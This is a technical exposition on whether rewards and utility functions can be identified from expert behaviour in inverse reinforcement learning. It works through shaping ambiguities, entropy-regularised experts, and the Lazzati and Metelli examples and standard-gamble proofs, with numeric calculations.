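Suppose an expert starts in s0, goes left to state x or right to state y, collects one more reward there and stops. With γ = 1, Φ(s0) = 0, Φ(x) = 1 and Φ(y) = 0.3, shaping has this effect:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left from s0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going right from s0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second step, in x | 1 | 0 |
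| Second step, in y | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total after left | 1 | 1 |
| Total after right | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The expert goes left under the true reward because of what it will receive in x, and under the shaped reward because the move itself is rewarded. Observing the expert go left, however many times, would therefore not reveal which reward it has.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, shows that scaling and shaping are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, many more changes preserve them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe all such changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The new value of each state can be any number Ψ(s), as long as the new reward makes the expected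 sum of the immediate reward and the next state's discounted value equal to Ψ(s) for every optimal action and lower than Ψ(s) for every other action. The shortfall can be any size. In the example, going right is worse than going left by 0.2, but the choice would be the same if it were worse by 0.001 or by 50.

### Which ambiguities matter

Some differences between rewards don't matter for a given use. Skalse and colleagues treat the data and the intended use as two functions of the reward. The data are good enough for a use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. For example, someone computing an optimal policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place doesn't need to distinguish the true reward from the shaped one, because going left is optimal under both.

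By this test, almost every source of data that Skalse and colleagues consider is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is a set of error-free comparisons between pairs of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. These comparisons give only the order of the trajectories, not whether a chance of the best one is worth the risk of the worst, so they aren't enough when the environment involves chance. For the same reason, the utility function is undetermined in environments without chance.

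Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is much harder. Suppose the observer has recorded the example's shaped reward as a table with one entry for each state and action, and then left and right swap destinations. Under the true reward, left now yields 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 and right yields 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the expert goes right. The table still gives 1 for left and 0.8 for right, so the observer wrongly predicts left.

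Recording the reward for each transition, including the next state, does not avoid this problem, although the shaping terms would then move with the destinations. A transition that never occurs in the first environment can have any reward. The problem remains even if every transition occurs. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability and truly earns 1 in either case. Rewards of 101 and −99 have the same average, so a risk-neutral expert would behave identically. If the probabilities change to 0.51 and 0.49, the average under the false rewards becomes 0.51 · 101 − 0.49 · 99 = 3, while the true average remains 1.

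Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the transition probabilities for a state and action change, even slightly, then for any desired average reward, some reward function fits the old environment and gives that state and action the desired average in the new one. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the remaining problem is shaping.

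When exact recovery fails, a weaker goal may still be achievable. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a leader and a follower who respond to each other, and looks for a reward that gives the follower the same best responses, even if it isn't the follower's exact reward. But observing only one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for that.

### What makes a reward identifiable

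Most positive results assume an expert that randomises in a particular way. An entropy-regularised expert maximises its expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choices, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads them and λ > 0 sets how much it values variety. Such an expert takes every action with positive probability, and takes better actions more often. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s and V(s) the value of the state, both including the entropy bonus, then

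π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

The choice frequencies therefore show how much better one action is than another. If λ = 1 and the expert takes action a 73 per cent of the time and action b 27 per cent, then a is worth about 1 more than b, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. A perfectly optimal expert would always take action a, whether the difference were 1 or 0.001. Since the observer knows λ, the scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous.

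Shaping remains. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π with positive probabilities and any values v(s), exactly one reward makes π optimal and v the value function:

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ p(s′ | s, a)·v(s′).

With n states and k actions, the reward table has nk entries. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent entries, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free values v(s), one for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, an observer has to infer 40 numbers from 30. Adding w(s) to each v(s) is the same as shaping the reward with the potential −w(s).

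To remove this freedom, one can observe a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor. A case with two states, s and t, shows how this works. In each state the expert can stay or move to the other one. Let the discount factors be γ1 and γ2, and let D1 and D2 be the amounts by which t is more valuable than s to the first and second expert. The formula for f gives, for expert i,

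f(s, stay) − f(s, move) = λ·log(π_i(stay | s)/π_i(move | s)) + γ_i·D_i,

f(t, stay) − f(s, stay) = λ·log(π_i(stay | t)/π_i(stay | s)) + (1 − γ_i)·D_i.

The left-hand sides are the same for both experts. Let A be the second expert's logarithmic term in the first equation minus the first expert's, and let B be the corresponding difference in the second equation. The observer can compute A and B from the two policies, and equating the right-hand sides gives

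γ1·D1 − γ2·D2 = A and (1 − γ1)·D1 − (1 − γ2)·D2 = B.

Adding the two equations gives D1 − D2 = A + B. Substituting D2 = D1 − A − B into the first equation then gives

D1 = ((1 − γ2)·A − γ2·B)/(γ1 − γ2).

The observer now knows how much more the first expert values t than s, and from this can calculate the whole reward table up to a constant. One patient expert would not be enough, because it might stay in t for the reward there or for rewards it expects later. A less patient expert gives the future less weight, so comparing the two experts distinguishes these reasons.

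The last equation divides by γ1 − γ2, so an error in the numerator grows by a factor of 2.5 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and by a factor of 100 if they are 0.9 and 0.89. The reward is identifiable in both cases, but recovering it is much less stable in the second, where an observer would need extremely accurate estimates of the policies.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two experts that differ in their discount factors or in their transition probabilities. The two environments must differ enough that the observer can separate the experts' value functions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition through shaping. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same altered reward, that reward fits both experts,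 and identification fails unless both potentials are constant.

Another approach, taken by Amin and Singh in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), lets the observer choose the environments. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, demonstrations in several suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward up to a shift and a positive factor. The factor remains undetermined because the expert adds no entropy bonus, so its choices don't depend on the reward's scale. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, to generalise to new ones rather than imitate the expert in those already seen.

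*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies entropy-regularised experts that share a reward but face different transition probabilities and discount factors. Prediction may not require full identification. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof from 2022 that linearly independent transition matrices across the environments guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified.

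A single environment can also be enough if the reward has a restricted form. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues asked which decision processes make the reward identifiable, and noted that researchers didn't know whether any existed. Their analysis assumes an entropy-regularised expert, a deterministic environment, a finite horizon and a reward function that doesn't change between steps. Cao and colleagues extend it to stochastic environments.

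The finite horizon has a similar effect to a second discount factor. At the last step, the only future reward is a known final one, so the expert's choices there reveal the immediate rewards up to one unknown value per state. Its choices at earlier steps supply further equations, which determine the unknown values if different sequences of actions spend sufficiently varied amounts of time in each state. In a deterministic environment, if the expert can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 is enough.

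The method fails if the states form two groups and the expert must alternate between them. In that case, adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other does not change the expert's behaviour.

One can also require the reward to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues find that some observed policies then have no solution, because there is only one unknown per state but an equation for every state and action. If a solution exists and the environment is deterministic, the solution is unique up to a constant exactly when a chain of shared predecessors links all the states. Two states share a predecessor if the expert can reach both from the same state in one step. Like requiring strict monotonicity in utility learning, this restriction reduces the number of possible explanations and may leave none for some behaviour.

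Recent work extends these results but does not remove the basic ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, a fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces the same limit to a 2002 econometrics result by Magnac and Thesmar. Economists and machine learning researchers use different normalisations to select one reward from the set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses prior assumptions about sparsity and rank.

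All the results for entropy-regularised experts depend on the form of the randomness in the expert's choices. Skalse and colleagues warn that people are rarely perfectly optimal and rarely follow the entropy-regularised model exactly. If an observer mistakes a person's lapses of attention for entropy regularisation, the formula will still return a reward, but it may be wrong.

### Finitely many unknowns and infinitely many

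Rewards and utilities share one harmless ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that an agent's preferences over all lotteries between trajectories would determine its reward, on the reachable part of the environment, up to positive scaling and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. These are the changes that multiply every return by a positive number and add a constant. They correspond to the free choice of unit and zero in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which the conditions U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H fix.

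In reward learning, the observer cannot separate what the expert gets now from what it expects later. This ambiguity does not arise in utility learning, because the observer knows every reward and when it arrives. But the observer still does not know how much the expert values one total reward compared with another.

Rewards and utilities also differ in the number of unknowns. A reward table has finitely many entries, and two suitable environments can supply enough equations to determine all of them up to a constant. A utility function has a value at every point of an interval, and any finite collection of environments leaves gaps between the possible returns where the expert's behaviour does not determine the utility. The random choices of an entropy-regularised expert would not help inside the gaps, because they depend on U only through its values at possible returns.

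The remaining ambiguity about utilities is not necessarily worse than the ambiguity about rewards. Each free value v(s) in the reward problem can be any real number, unless the observer limits the size of the rewards. A utility has to increase, so its known values bound it at the points between them. If U(1) = 0.8 and U(1.1) = 0.9, then U(1.05) lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and a guess of 0.85 is wrong by less than 0.05.

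## What goes wrong if a compatible but wrong utility is used?

An observer who picks one utility from the feasible set can predict the wrong action, build an imitator that serves the expert badly, or misjudge how much the expert values a policy. Lazzati and Metelli construct examples of all three errors. In each example, the horizon is 2, so U runs from 0 to 2, and only the action at the first step matters.

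### Prediction when the odds change

In the first example, the new environment changes only the transition probabilities after action a2:

| Return | a1, both environments | a2, original | a2, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the original environment the expert takes a1. Its utility must therefore satisfy

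¼·(U(0.25) + U(0.75) + U(1)) ≥ ½·(U(0.25) + U(0.75)),

which simplifies to U(0.25) + U(0.75) ≤ U(1). Two utilities that meet this condition, A and B, give these expected utilities in the new environment:

| Utility | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | a1 | a2, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.7475 | 0.597 |

An expert with utility A would switch to a2, and one with utility B would stay with a1.

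Both choices depend on the utility only through the ratio ρ = (U(0.25) + U(0.75))/U(1). Any increasing utility has a ρ between 0 and 2, and the expert's original choice implies that ρ is at most 1. In the new environment, a1 is at least as good as a2 if ¼·(1 + ρ) ≥ 0.3, which means ρ ≥ 0.2. Utility A has a ρ of about 0.015 and utility B one of about 0.50, so a2 is better under A and a1 is better under B, even though both utilities are compatible with the original choice.

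Now suppose the new a2 gives a return of 1 with probability q, and 0 otherwise. Then a1 is at least as good as a2 if ρ ≥ 4q − 1. Every expert takes a1 if q ≤ ¼ and a2 if q ≥ ¾, because one action then dominates the other. This expert's ρ is at most 1, so the observer also knows that a2 is optimal for it if q ≥ ½. The original choice has therefore halved the range of q in which the observer can't predict the expert's action, from between ¼ and ¾ to between ¼ and ½, but this range still includes q = 0.3.

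### Prediction when the rewards change

The second example keeps the transition probabilities and changes the rewards. Action a1 leads to states x and y with equal probability, while a2 leads to x with probability 0.9 and to y with probability 0.1. In the original environment, a2 earns 0.5 at once, a1 earns nothing, and the second reward is 0 in x and 1 in y. In the new environment a1 earns the 0.5, a2 earns nothing, and x and y swap rewards. This gives the following returns:

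| Action | Original environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 or 1, with probability 0.5 each | 0.5 or 1.5, with probability 0.5 each |
| a2 | 0.5 with probability 0.9, 1.5 with probability 0.1 | 1 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 |

The expert again takes a1 in the original environment, so 0.5·U(1) ≥ 0.9·U(0.5) + 0.1·U(1.5), or

U(1.5) ≤ 5·U(1) − 9·U(0.5).

Lazzati and Metelli print this inequality with the opposite sign, which would exclude both utilities they then use. Both have U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, but U(1) is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The right-hand side is 3.6 for the first and 3.1 for the second, so both are feasible under the inequality as written here.

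In the new environment, a1 has an expected utility of (0.1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.80 under both utilities, while a2 has 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 under the first and 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 under the second. The optimal action is therefore a2 under the first utility and a1 under the second, so a difference of 0.1 at a single return changes the predicted action.

The loss from this error may be small, though. An expert with the first utility would lose only 0.01 by taking a1, and one with the second would lose 0.08 by taking a2. In the earlier example, the corresponding losses are 0.092 and 0.1505. Lazzati and Metelli's criterion counts all of these as failures, because it depends only on whether the optimal policies coincide.

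In both examples, the possible returns are the same in the two environments. Lazzati and Metelli also give variants in which a2 earns an extra 0.001, which introduces new returns, and the predictions still conflict. Unfamiliar returns can cause much larger errors. In the two-step environment from the first section, for example, U(x) could equal U(1)·x^k between 0 and 1 for any positive k. If the expert later chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that returns 1 or 0, then with k = 10 it gambles when the chance of 1 is above 0.1 per cent, but with k = 1/10 it does so only above 93 per cent.

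### Imitation

In the third example, action a1 gives a sure return of 0.5, a2 gives 1 with probability 0.09 and otherwise 0, and a3 gives a sure 0. The expert takes a1. Two feasible utilities value the actions as follows:

| Utility | U(0.5) | U(1) | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 1.111 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 1.099 | 1.1 | 1.099 | 0.099 | 0 |

Someone who infers utility C may build a machine that takes a2, which is optimal under C because it ties with a1. If the expert's true utility is D, the machine loses 1.099 − 0.099 = 1, half the utility scale. A machine that takes a3 with probability α and a2 otherwise loses 0.1·α under C and 1 + 0.099·α under D. So for any ε up to 0.1, some policy is within ε of the optimum under C but loses at least 1 under D.

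Other numbers give a larger loss. Let a2 give 1 with probability 0.01, let C have U(0.5) = 0.01 and U(1) = 1, and let D have U(0.5) = 1.98 and U(1) = 1.99. The two actions still tie under C, but a2 loses about 1.96 out of 2 under D.

The example depends on the tie. The expert's policy is optimal under every feasible utility, so a builder who breaks ties in favour of the expert's action would choose a1 and lose nothing. But a builder who knows the expert's action can copy it without inferring a utility. Near-ties also cause problems because planning programs often find only approximate optima. If U(1) under C were 1.1 instead of 1.111, a1 would be better by 0.001, and a program with a tolerance of 0.01 could still return a2.

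Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the goal is to imitate an expert, the inferred preferences don't have to be the expert's real ones as long as they help the imitation. They do have to be real if the goal is to understand the expert's motives. Utility C is an example of false preferences that may not help imitation.

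Copying is no longer a safe alternative if the imitator has to work in a different environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, mention demonstrations recorded in a simulator for use in the real world, where the recorded policy can fail. They find that compatible rewards, like compatible utilities, lead to different policies in the new environment, so the builder needs a rule for choosing among them. Imitation then has the same problem as prediction. In the example with new odds, a builder who relied on utility A would choose a2, which would leave an expert with utility B worse off by 0.1505.

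### Evaluation

Write J_U(π) for the expected utility of policy π under U. The error measure that Lazzati and Metelli use for evaluation is then the distance

d(U, V) = max over policies π of |J_U(π) − J_V(π)|.

In the paper's last example, actions a1, a2 and a3 give sure returns of 0, 1 and 2. Both a2 and a3 lead to a state with a second reward of 1, but only a3 also earns 1 at the first step. The printed description lists a2 twice where one entry should be a3, but the intended setup is clear from the stated returns. The expert takes a3. Two feasible utilities agree at returns 0 and 2, but one has U(1) = 0.1 and the other has U(1) = 1.1. The expected utilities of a policy that takes a2 with probability p therefore differ by p. This difference is largest when p = 1, which gives d = 1.

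This environment involves no chance, so every expert would take a3 and the observer learns nothing from the choice. The distance can come arbitrarily close to 2, since U(1) can be almost 0 or almost 2.

A choice that rules out more utilities may still leave very different ones. In the two-step environment from the first section, the expert's choice of a1 excludes two thirds of the admissible pairs (U(1), U(1.5)), but both (0.01, 0.02) and (1.99, 1.992) remain. The expected utility of a2 is 0.018 under the first pair and 1.9916 under the second, so the distance between these utilities is still at least 1.97.

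A small distance does guarantee good imitation in the same environment. Suppose d(U, V) ≤ δ, and let π_U and π_V be optimal under U and V. Then

J_U(π_U) ≤ J_V(π_U) + δ ≤ J_V(π_V) + δ ≤ J_U(π_V) + 2δ.

The first and last steps use the distance between U and V, and the middle one holds because π_V is optimal under V. An imitator that follows π_V therefore loses at most 2δ under U. But a small loss doesn't imply that the utilities are close. In the example with three sure returns, the two utilities are a distance of 1 apart, yet both lead to perfect imitation because a3 is always best.

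A smaller distance between utilities does not always mean better prediction either. Utilities A and B are 0.485 apart in the original environment, where they differ most on a2, but only 0.2425 apart in the new one. Yet the best action is the same under both utilities in the original environment, where a1 is well ahead, and differs between them in the new one, where the two actions are closer in value.

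### Comparisons that the expert never made

In the example with new odds, the expert's original choice shows that

¼·U(0) − ¼·U(0.25) − ¼·U(0.75) + ¼·U(1)

is not negative. In the new environment, the advantage of a1 over a2 is

−0.45·U(0) + 0.25·U(0.25) + 0.25·U(0.75) − 0.05·U(1),

and the sign of the first sum does not determine the sign of the second. The observer is using a choice between one pair of lotteries to predict a choice between another.

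The outcome is different if the new a2 gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its advantage over a1 is then

½·U(0) + ½·U(1) − ¼·(U(0) + U(0.25) + U(0.75) + U(1)),

which is exactly the first sum. Although the expert has never seen this lottery, its original choice already shows that a2 is at least as good as a1.

Evaluation also involves comparisons with other lotteries. If U(1) = 0.1, the expert would give up a sure return of 1 for a 5 per cent chance of 2 and nothing otherwise. If U(1) = 1.1, it would require a 55 per cent chance. The expert has never been offered such a gamble. In the imitation example, the expert did choose between a1 and a2, so the observer knows which is at least as good, but not how much better it is.

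Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward learned from an entropy-regularised expert in one environment transfers only to environments where behaviour would reveal similar enough information about the reward.

### A test for settled comparisons

The ambiguity does not affect a comparison between two policies if every utility that fits the observed behaviour ranks them the same way. This requirement is narrower than the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, which covers every reward the expert might have had.

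One can check the requirement with a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The unknowns are the values of U at 0, at H and at every return that is possible in the original or the new environment. The constraints are:

- U(0) = 0, U(H) = H, and U never falls from one listed return to the next.
- The expert's policy is at least as good as every deterministic alternative in the original environment.

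Let p_1(g) and p_2(g) be the probabilities of return g under the two policies in the new environment. The program minimises and then maximises

Σ U(g) · (p_1(g) − p_2(g)).

If the minimum is zero or more, the first policy is at least as good as the second under every feasible utility. If the maximum is zero or less, the second is at least as good under every feasible utility. If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, the first policy is better under some feasible utilities and worse under others.

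These constraints allow U to be flat in places, although a permitted utility must be strictly increasing. The test still works if at least one strictly increasing utility fits the data, which the observer should check first. Mixing a tiny share of that utility into a partly flat solution gives a permitted utility with almost the same value of the sum. The minimum and maximum are therefore the correct limits, even if no permitted utility reaches them.

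Listing every alternative policy may be impractical, but one can avoid it by adding an unknown V_n(s, y) for each state s and accumulated reward y with n steps to go. The second constraint above then becomes

V_0(s, y) = U(y),

V_n(s, y) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_(n−1)(s′, y + r(s, a)) for every action a,

expected utility of the expert's policy ≥ V_H(s0, 0).

The first two lines ensure that V_H(s0, 0) is at least as high as the expected utility of any policy, so the third can hold only if the expert's policy is optimal. Conversely, if that policy is optimal, the true optimal values satisfy all three lines. The number of constraints now grows with the number of combinations of state, step, accumulated reward and action, rather than with the number of policies.

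Applied to the prediction examples, the test gives these limits for the advantage of a1 over a2 in the new environment:

| New environment | Minimum | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New odds, a2 gives 1 with probability 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | unsettled |
| New odds, a2 gives 1 with probability 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | a2 at least as good |
| New rewards | −0.8 | 0.64 | unsettled |

The limits also show how large the loss from a mistake could be. In the first row, wrongly choosing a1 loses at most 0.1, while wrongly choosing a2 could lose almost 0.4. Predicting a whole policy takes more work, because the observer must compare it with every alternative in the new environment.

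In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do a closely related calculation for unknown rewards. They compute the smallest and largest difference in average return between two policies over all compatible rewards. They use this instead of the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, which they argue is often hard to check and doesn't measure how serious a failure would be.

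In their simulation, a hypothetical person called Alice attaches unknown values to three kinds of object on a road, and the observer has six pieces of feedback from her, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Given this feedback, her preference for always steering right over always steering left could be between −0.62 and 1.02. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the feedback doesn't settle which policy she prefers. The true value is 0.39. The midpoint of the range, 0.20, is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

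### How often would the errors occur?

Lazzati and Metelli prove that environments with these failures exist, not that they are common. One can roughly estimate how often the failures occur in their examples by giving equal weight to all feasible values of U at the returns involved.

For the example with new odds, let x = U(0.25)/U(1) and y = U(0.75)/U(1). The feasible points form the triangle 0 < x < y, x + y ≤ 1. Those that predict a2 also satisfy x + y < 0.2, and they form a triangle of the same shape with sides one fifth as long. So 1/25 of the feasible utilities, or 4 per cent, predict a2. Two utilities drawn at random from the feasible set would disagree in 2 · 0.04 · 0.96, or about 8 per cent, of cases.

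Conflicts are much more common in the example with new rewards. Let x = U(0.5)/U(1.5) and y = U(1)/U(1.5). The feasible points form a triangle with corners (0, 1/5), (0, 1) and (4/9, 1), whose area is 8/45. Utilities that predict a1 must also satisfy y ≤ 5(1 + x)/9, which restricts them to a triangle with corners (0, 1/5), (0, 5/9) and (2/7, 5/7). Its area is 16/315, or 2/7 of the total. Two utilities drawn uniformly at random from the feasible triangle would therefore predict different actions with probability 2 · (2/7) · (5/7), or about 41 per cent.

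In the imitation example, a1 and a2 tie exactly under a zero share of the feasible utilities. If the planner accepts any policy within 0.1 of the optimum, a2 is also acceptable when a1 leads it by at most 0.1. The pairs of U(0.5) and U(1) that meet this condition cover an area of about 0.19 out of 1.82, or roughly 11 per cent of the feasible utilities.

But real experts may not be spread evenly over the feasible set. Under utility A, for instance, a return of 0.75 is worth only 1 per cent as much as a return of 1. An observer who considers such curves implausible would expect far fewer than 4 per cent of experts to switch to a2. The conflict in the example with new rewards is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the two utilities there differ only in whether a return of 1 is worth 0.8 or 0.9.

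## Which environments together identify the utility?

An observer who sees the same expert in several environments can discard every utility function that fails to explain the expert's behaviour in at least one of them. The remaining functions form the intersection of the feasible sets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this intersection contains only the expert's true utility if the observer sees the expert in every possible environment. A finite number of environments cannot identify the utility exactly, but it can be enough to approximate it to any desired accuracy.

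### Combining two environments

When there are several environments, Lazzati and Metelli assume that a single utility function makes the expert's policy optimal in all of them. A candidate utility must therefore satisfy the inequalities from each environment.

The two-step environment from the first section gives an example. If the expert chooses a1 there, its utility must satisfy

U(1.5) ≤ ⅓·U(2) + ⅔·U(1).

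The right-hand side is the expected utility of a gamble that returns 2 with probability ⅓ and 1 otherwise. The choice of a1 therefore shows only that the expert finds this gamble at least as good as a sure return of 1.5.

Now suppose that a second environment offers a sure 1.5 or a gamble that returns 2 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise. The expert takes the sure return. Writing u = U(1) and v = U(1.5) as before, the two choices together require

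½ + ¾u ≤ v ≤ (2 + 2u)/3.

For a given u, the remaining values of v cover a length of (2 − u)/12. Integrating this length over u from 0 to 2 gives an area of 1/6, which is one twelfth of the triangle of admissible pairs, compared with one third after the first choice alone. The utility x⁴/8 is consistent with both choices, since its v of about 0.63 lies within the remaining range for its u, 0.59 to 0.75.

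More choices of this kind would narrow the range between ¼ and ⅓ towards the one probability at which the expert finds the gamble and the sure return equally good.

### Standard gambles

In decision theory, a standard gamble is a choice between a sure return and a gamble that yields either a higher or a lower return. The indifference probability is the chance of the higher return at which the agent finds both options equally good.

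One proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs the utility function from standard gambles. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By the continuity axiom, each outcome in between has a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The gamble's expected utility is p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p, so the outcome's utility must also be p. For example, if the worst outcome is 0 euros and the best is 100 euros, someone who is indifferent between 30 euros and a 40 per cent chance of 100 euros has a utility of 0.4 for 30 euros.

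The idea that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an agent's ranking of outcomes goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Wakker (2010), in *Expected utility with known probabilities*, treats the same problem of finding unknown utilities when the probabilities are known. Lazzati and Metelli turn the standard gamble from his textbook into an environment.

### The theorem and its construction

Their Proposition 4.5 applies to any fixed set of at least three states, any fixed set of at least two actions, any fixed horizon of at least 2 and any permitted utility U. Suppose that, for every starting state and every choice of transition probabilities and rewards, the observer knows all the deterministic policies that are optimal for an expert with utility U. Then U is the only permitted utility function that fits this knowledge.

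The proof needs only one kind of environment. The observer sets the rewards so that three paths have returns l < g < h. In the starting state, action a1 leads to the path with return g for certain. Action a2 leads to the path with return h with probability q and to the path with return l with probability 1 − q. Any other actions in the starting state have the same effect as a1. After this first step, actions make no difference, and the expert follows its path to the end of the episode. Three states are enough because transitions and rewards may change from step to step, so the starting state can also belong to one of the paths later.

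The expert has one real decision, between a sure g and a gamble with expected utility

(1 − q)·U(l) + q·U(h).

As q rises from 0 to 1, this value rises steadily from U(l) to U(h). Since l < g < h and U is strictly increasing, U(g) lies strictly between the two. Exactly one probability q* therefore satisfies

U(g) = (1 − q*)·U(l) + q*·U(h).

Only a1 is optimal when q is below q*, and only a2 is optimal when q is above it. Both are optimal at q*, so an observer who sees all the optimal policies can recognise q* by the tie. Even if the expert shows only one optimal policy in each environment, an observer who tries every q can still find q*, because that is where the expert switches from the sure return to the gamble.

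Solving for q* gives

q* = (U(g) − U(l))/(U(h) − U(l)).

The indifference probability is the share of the rise in utility from l to h that is reached at g. If g were halfway between l and h, a risk-neutral expert would switch at 0.5, a risk-averse expert at 0.5 or higher, and a risk-seeking expert at 0.5 or lower.

### Why U(1) takes more than one gamble

In these environments, the observer cannot set l = 0 and h = H, which would let each indifference probability give a utility directly through U(g) = q*·H. Both outcomes of the gamble start with action a2 in the same state, so they share the first reward. A total of 0 requires this reward to be 0, while a total of H requires it to be 1, because no step can earn more than 1. In general, h can exceed l by at most H − 1. Lazzati and Metelli give the same reason, although their closing remark refers to the first and second paths where their construction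 requires the second and third. The restriction would disappear if the first reward could also depend on the next state.

The proof therefore links three gambles, with indifference probabilities q', q'' and q''':

| Sure return | Lower outcome | Higher outcome | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | H | U(1.5) = q'·H + (1 − q')·U(1) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | U(1) = q''·U(1.5) + (1 − q'')·U(0.5) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | U(0.5) = q'''·U(1) |

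These are three equations in the three unknowns U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5). Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

U(1) = q''·(q'·H + (1 − q')·U(1)) + (1 − q'')·q'''·U(1).

Collecting the terms with U(1) on the left gives

U(1)·(1 − q''·(1 − q') − (1 − q'')·q''') = q'·q''·H.

The bracket equals q'q'' + (1 − q'')(1 − q'''), so

U(1) = q'q''H / (q'q'' + (1 − q'')(1 − q''')).

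All three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the denominator is positive and the solution is unique.

Suppose that H = 2 and the expert's utility is √(2x). Then U(0.5) = 1, U(1) ≈ 1.414 and U(1.5) ≈ 1.732, and the expert switches at

- q' = (1.732 − 1.414)/(2 − 1.414) ≈ 0.543,
- q'' = (1.414 − 1)/(1.732 − 1) ≈ 0.566,
- q''' = 1/1.414 ≈ 0.707.

The observer sees only these three probabilities. They give q'q'' ≈ 0.3070 and (1 − q'')(1 − q''') ≈ 0.1272, so U(1) ≈ 2 · 0.3070/0.4342 ≈ 1.414, which is the correct value. A risk-neutral expert would switch at 0.5 in all three gambles, and the formula would give U(1) = 1.

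The method works because each gamble compares two neighbouring steps in utility. The third, for example, shows that the rise from 0 to 0.5 is 0.707/0.293 ≈ 2.41 times the rise from 0.5 to 1. The three gambles together give the ratios between all four steps from 0 to H. Since the steps add up to H, the ratios determine their sizes.

With H = 2, two gambles would not be enough. The scale is fixed only at 0 and 2, so the observer needs one gamble that involves 0, whose outcomes cannot exceed 1, and another that involves 2, whose outcomes cannot be below 1. Even if both gambles have 1 as an outcome, they give only two equations for three unknown utilities, those of 1 and of the two sure returns. The third gamble adds an equation without a new unknown, because its outcomes are the sure returns of the other two.

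For longer horizons, two gambles do suffice. Let the expert choose first between a sure 1 and a gamble on H − 1 or 0, and then between a sure H − 1 and a gamble on H or 1. If the indifference probabilities are q1 and q2, then

U(1) = q1·U(H − 1) and U(H − 1) = q2·H + (1 − q2)·U(1),

which gives

U(1) = q1·q2·H/(1 − q1·(1 − q2)).

The outcomes of each gamble differ by H − 1, the largest gap the shared first reward allows. The construction fails when H = 2 because 1 and H − 1 are then the same return.

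### The rest of the curve

Once the observer knows U(1), a single gamble reveals the utility of any other return. For a return g between 0 and 1, the observer sets l = 0 and h = 1 and obtains U(g) = q*·U(1). For a return between 1 and H, it sets l = 1 and h = H and obtains

U(g) = q*·H + (1 − q*)·U(1).

For instance, the expert with utility √(2x) is indifferent between a sure 0.25 and an even gamble on 1 or 0. The observer concludes that U(0.25) is half of 1.414, or about 0.707. Repeating this for every g completes the proof.

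Identifying the utility takes far fewer environments than the theorem assumes. The observer needs only returns and values of q that are rational numbers. For each gamble, q* is the boundary between the rational values of q at which the expert takes the sure return and those at which it takes the gamble, even if q* is itself irrational. This gives U at every rational return between 0 and H.

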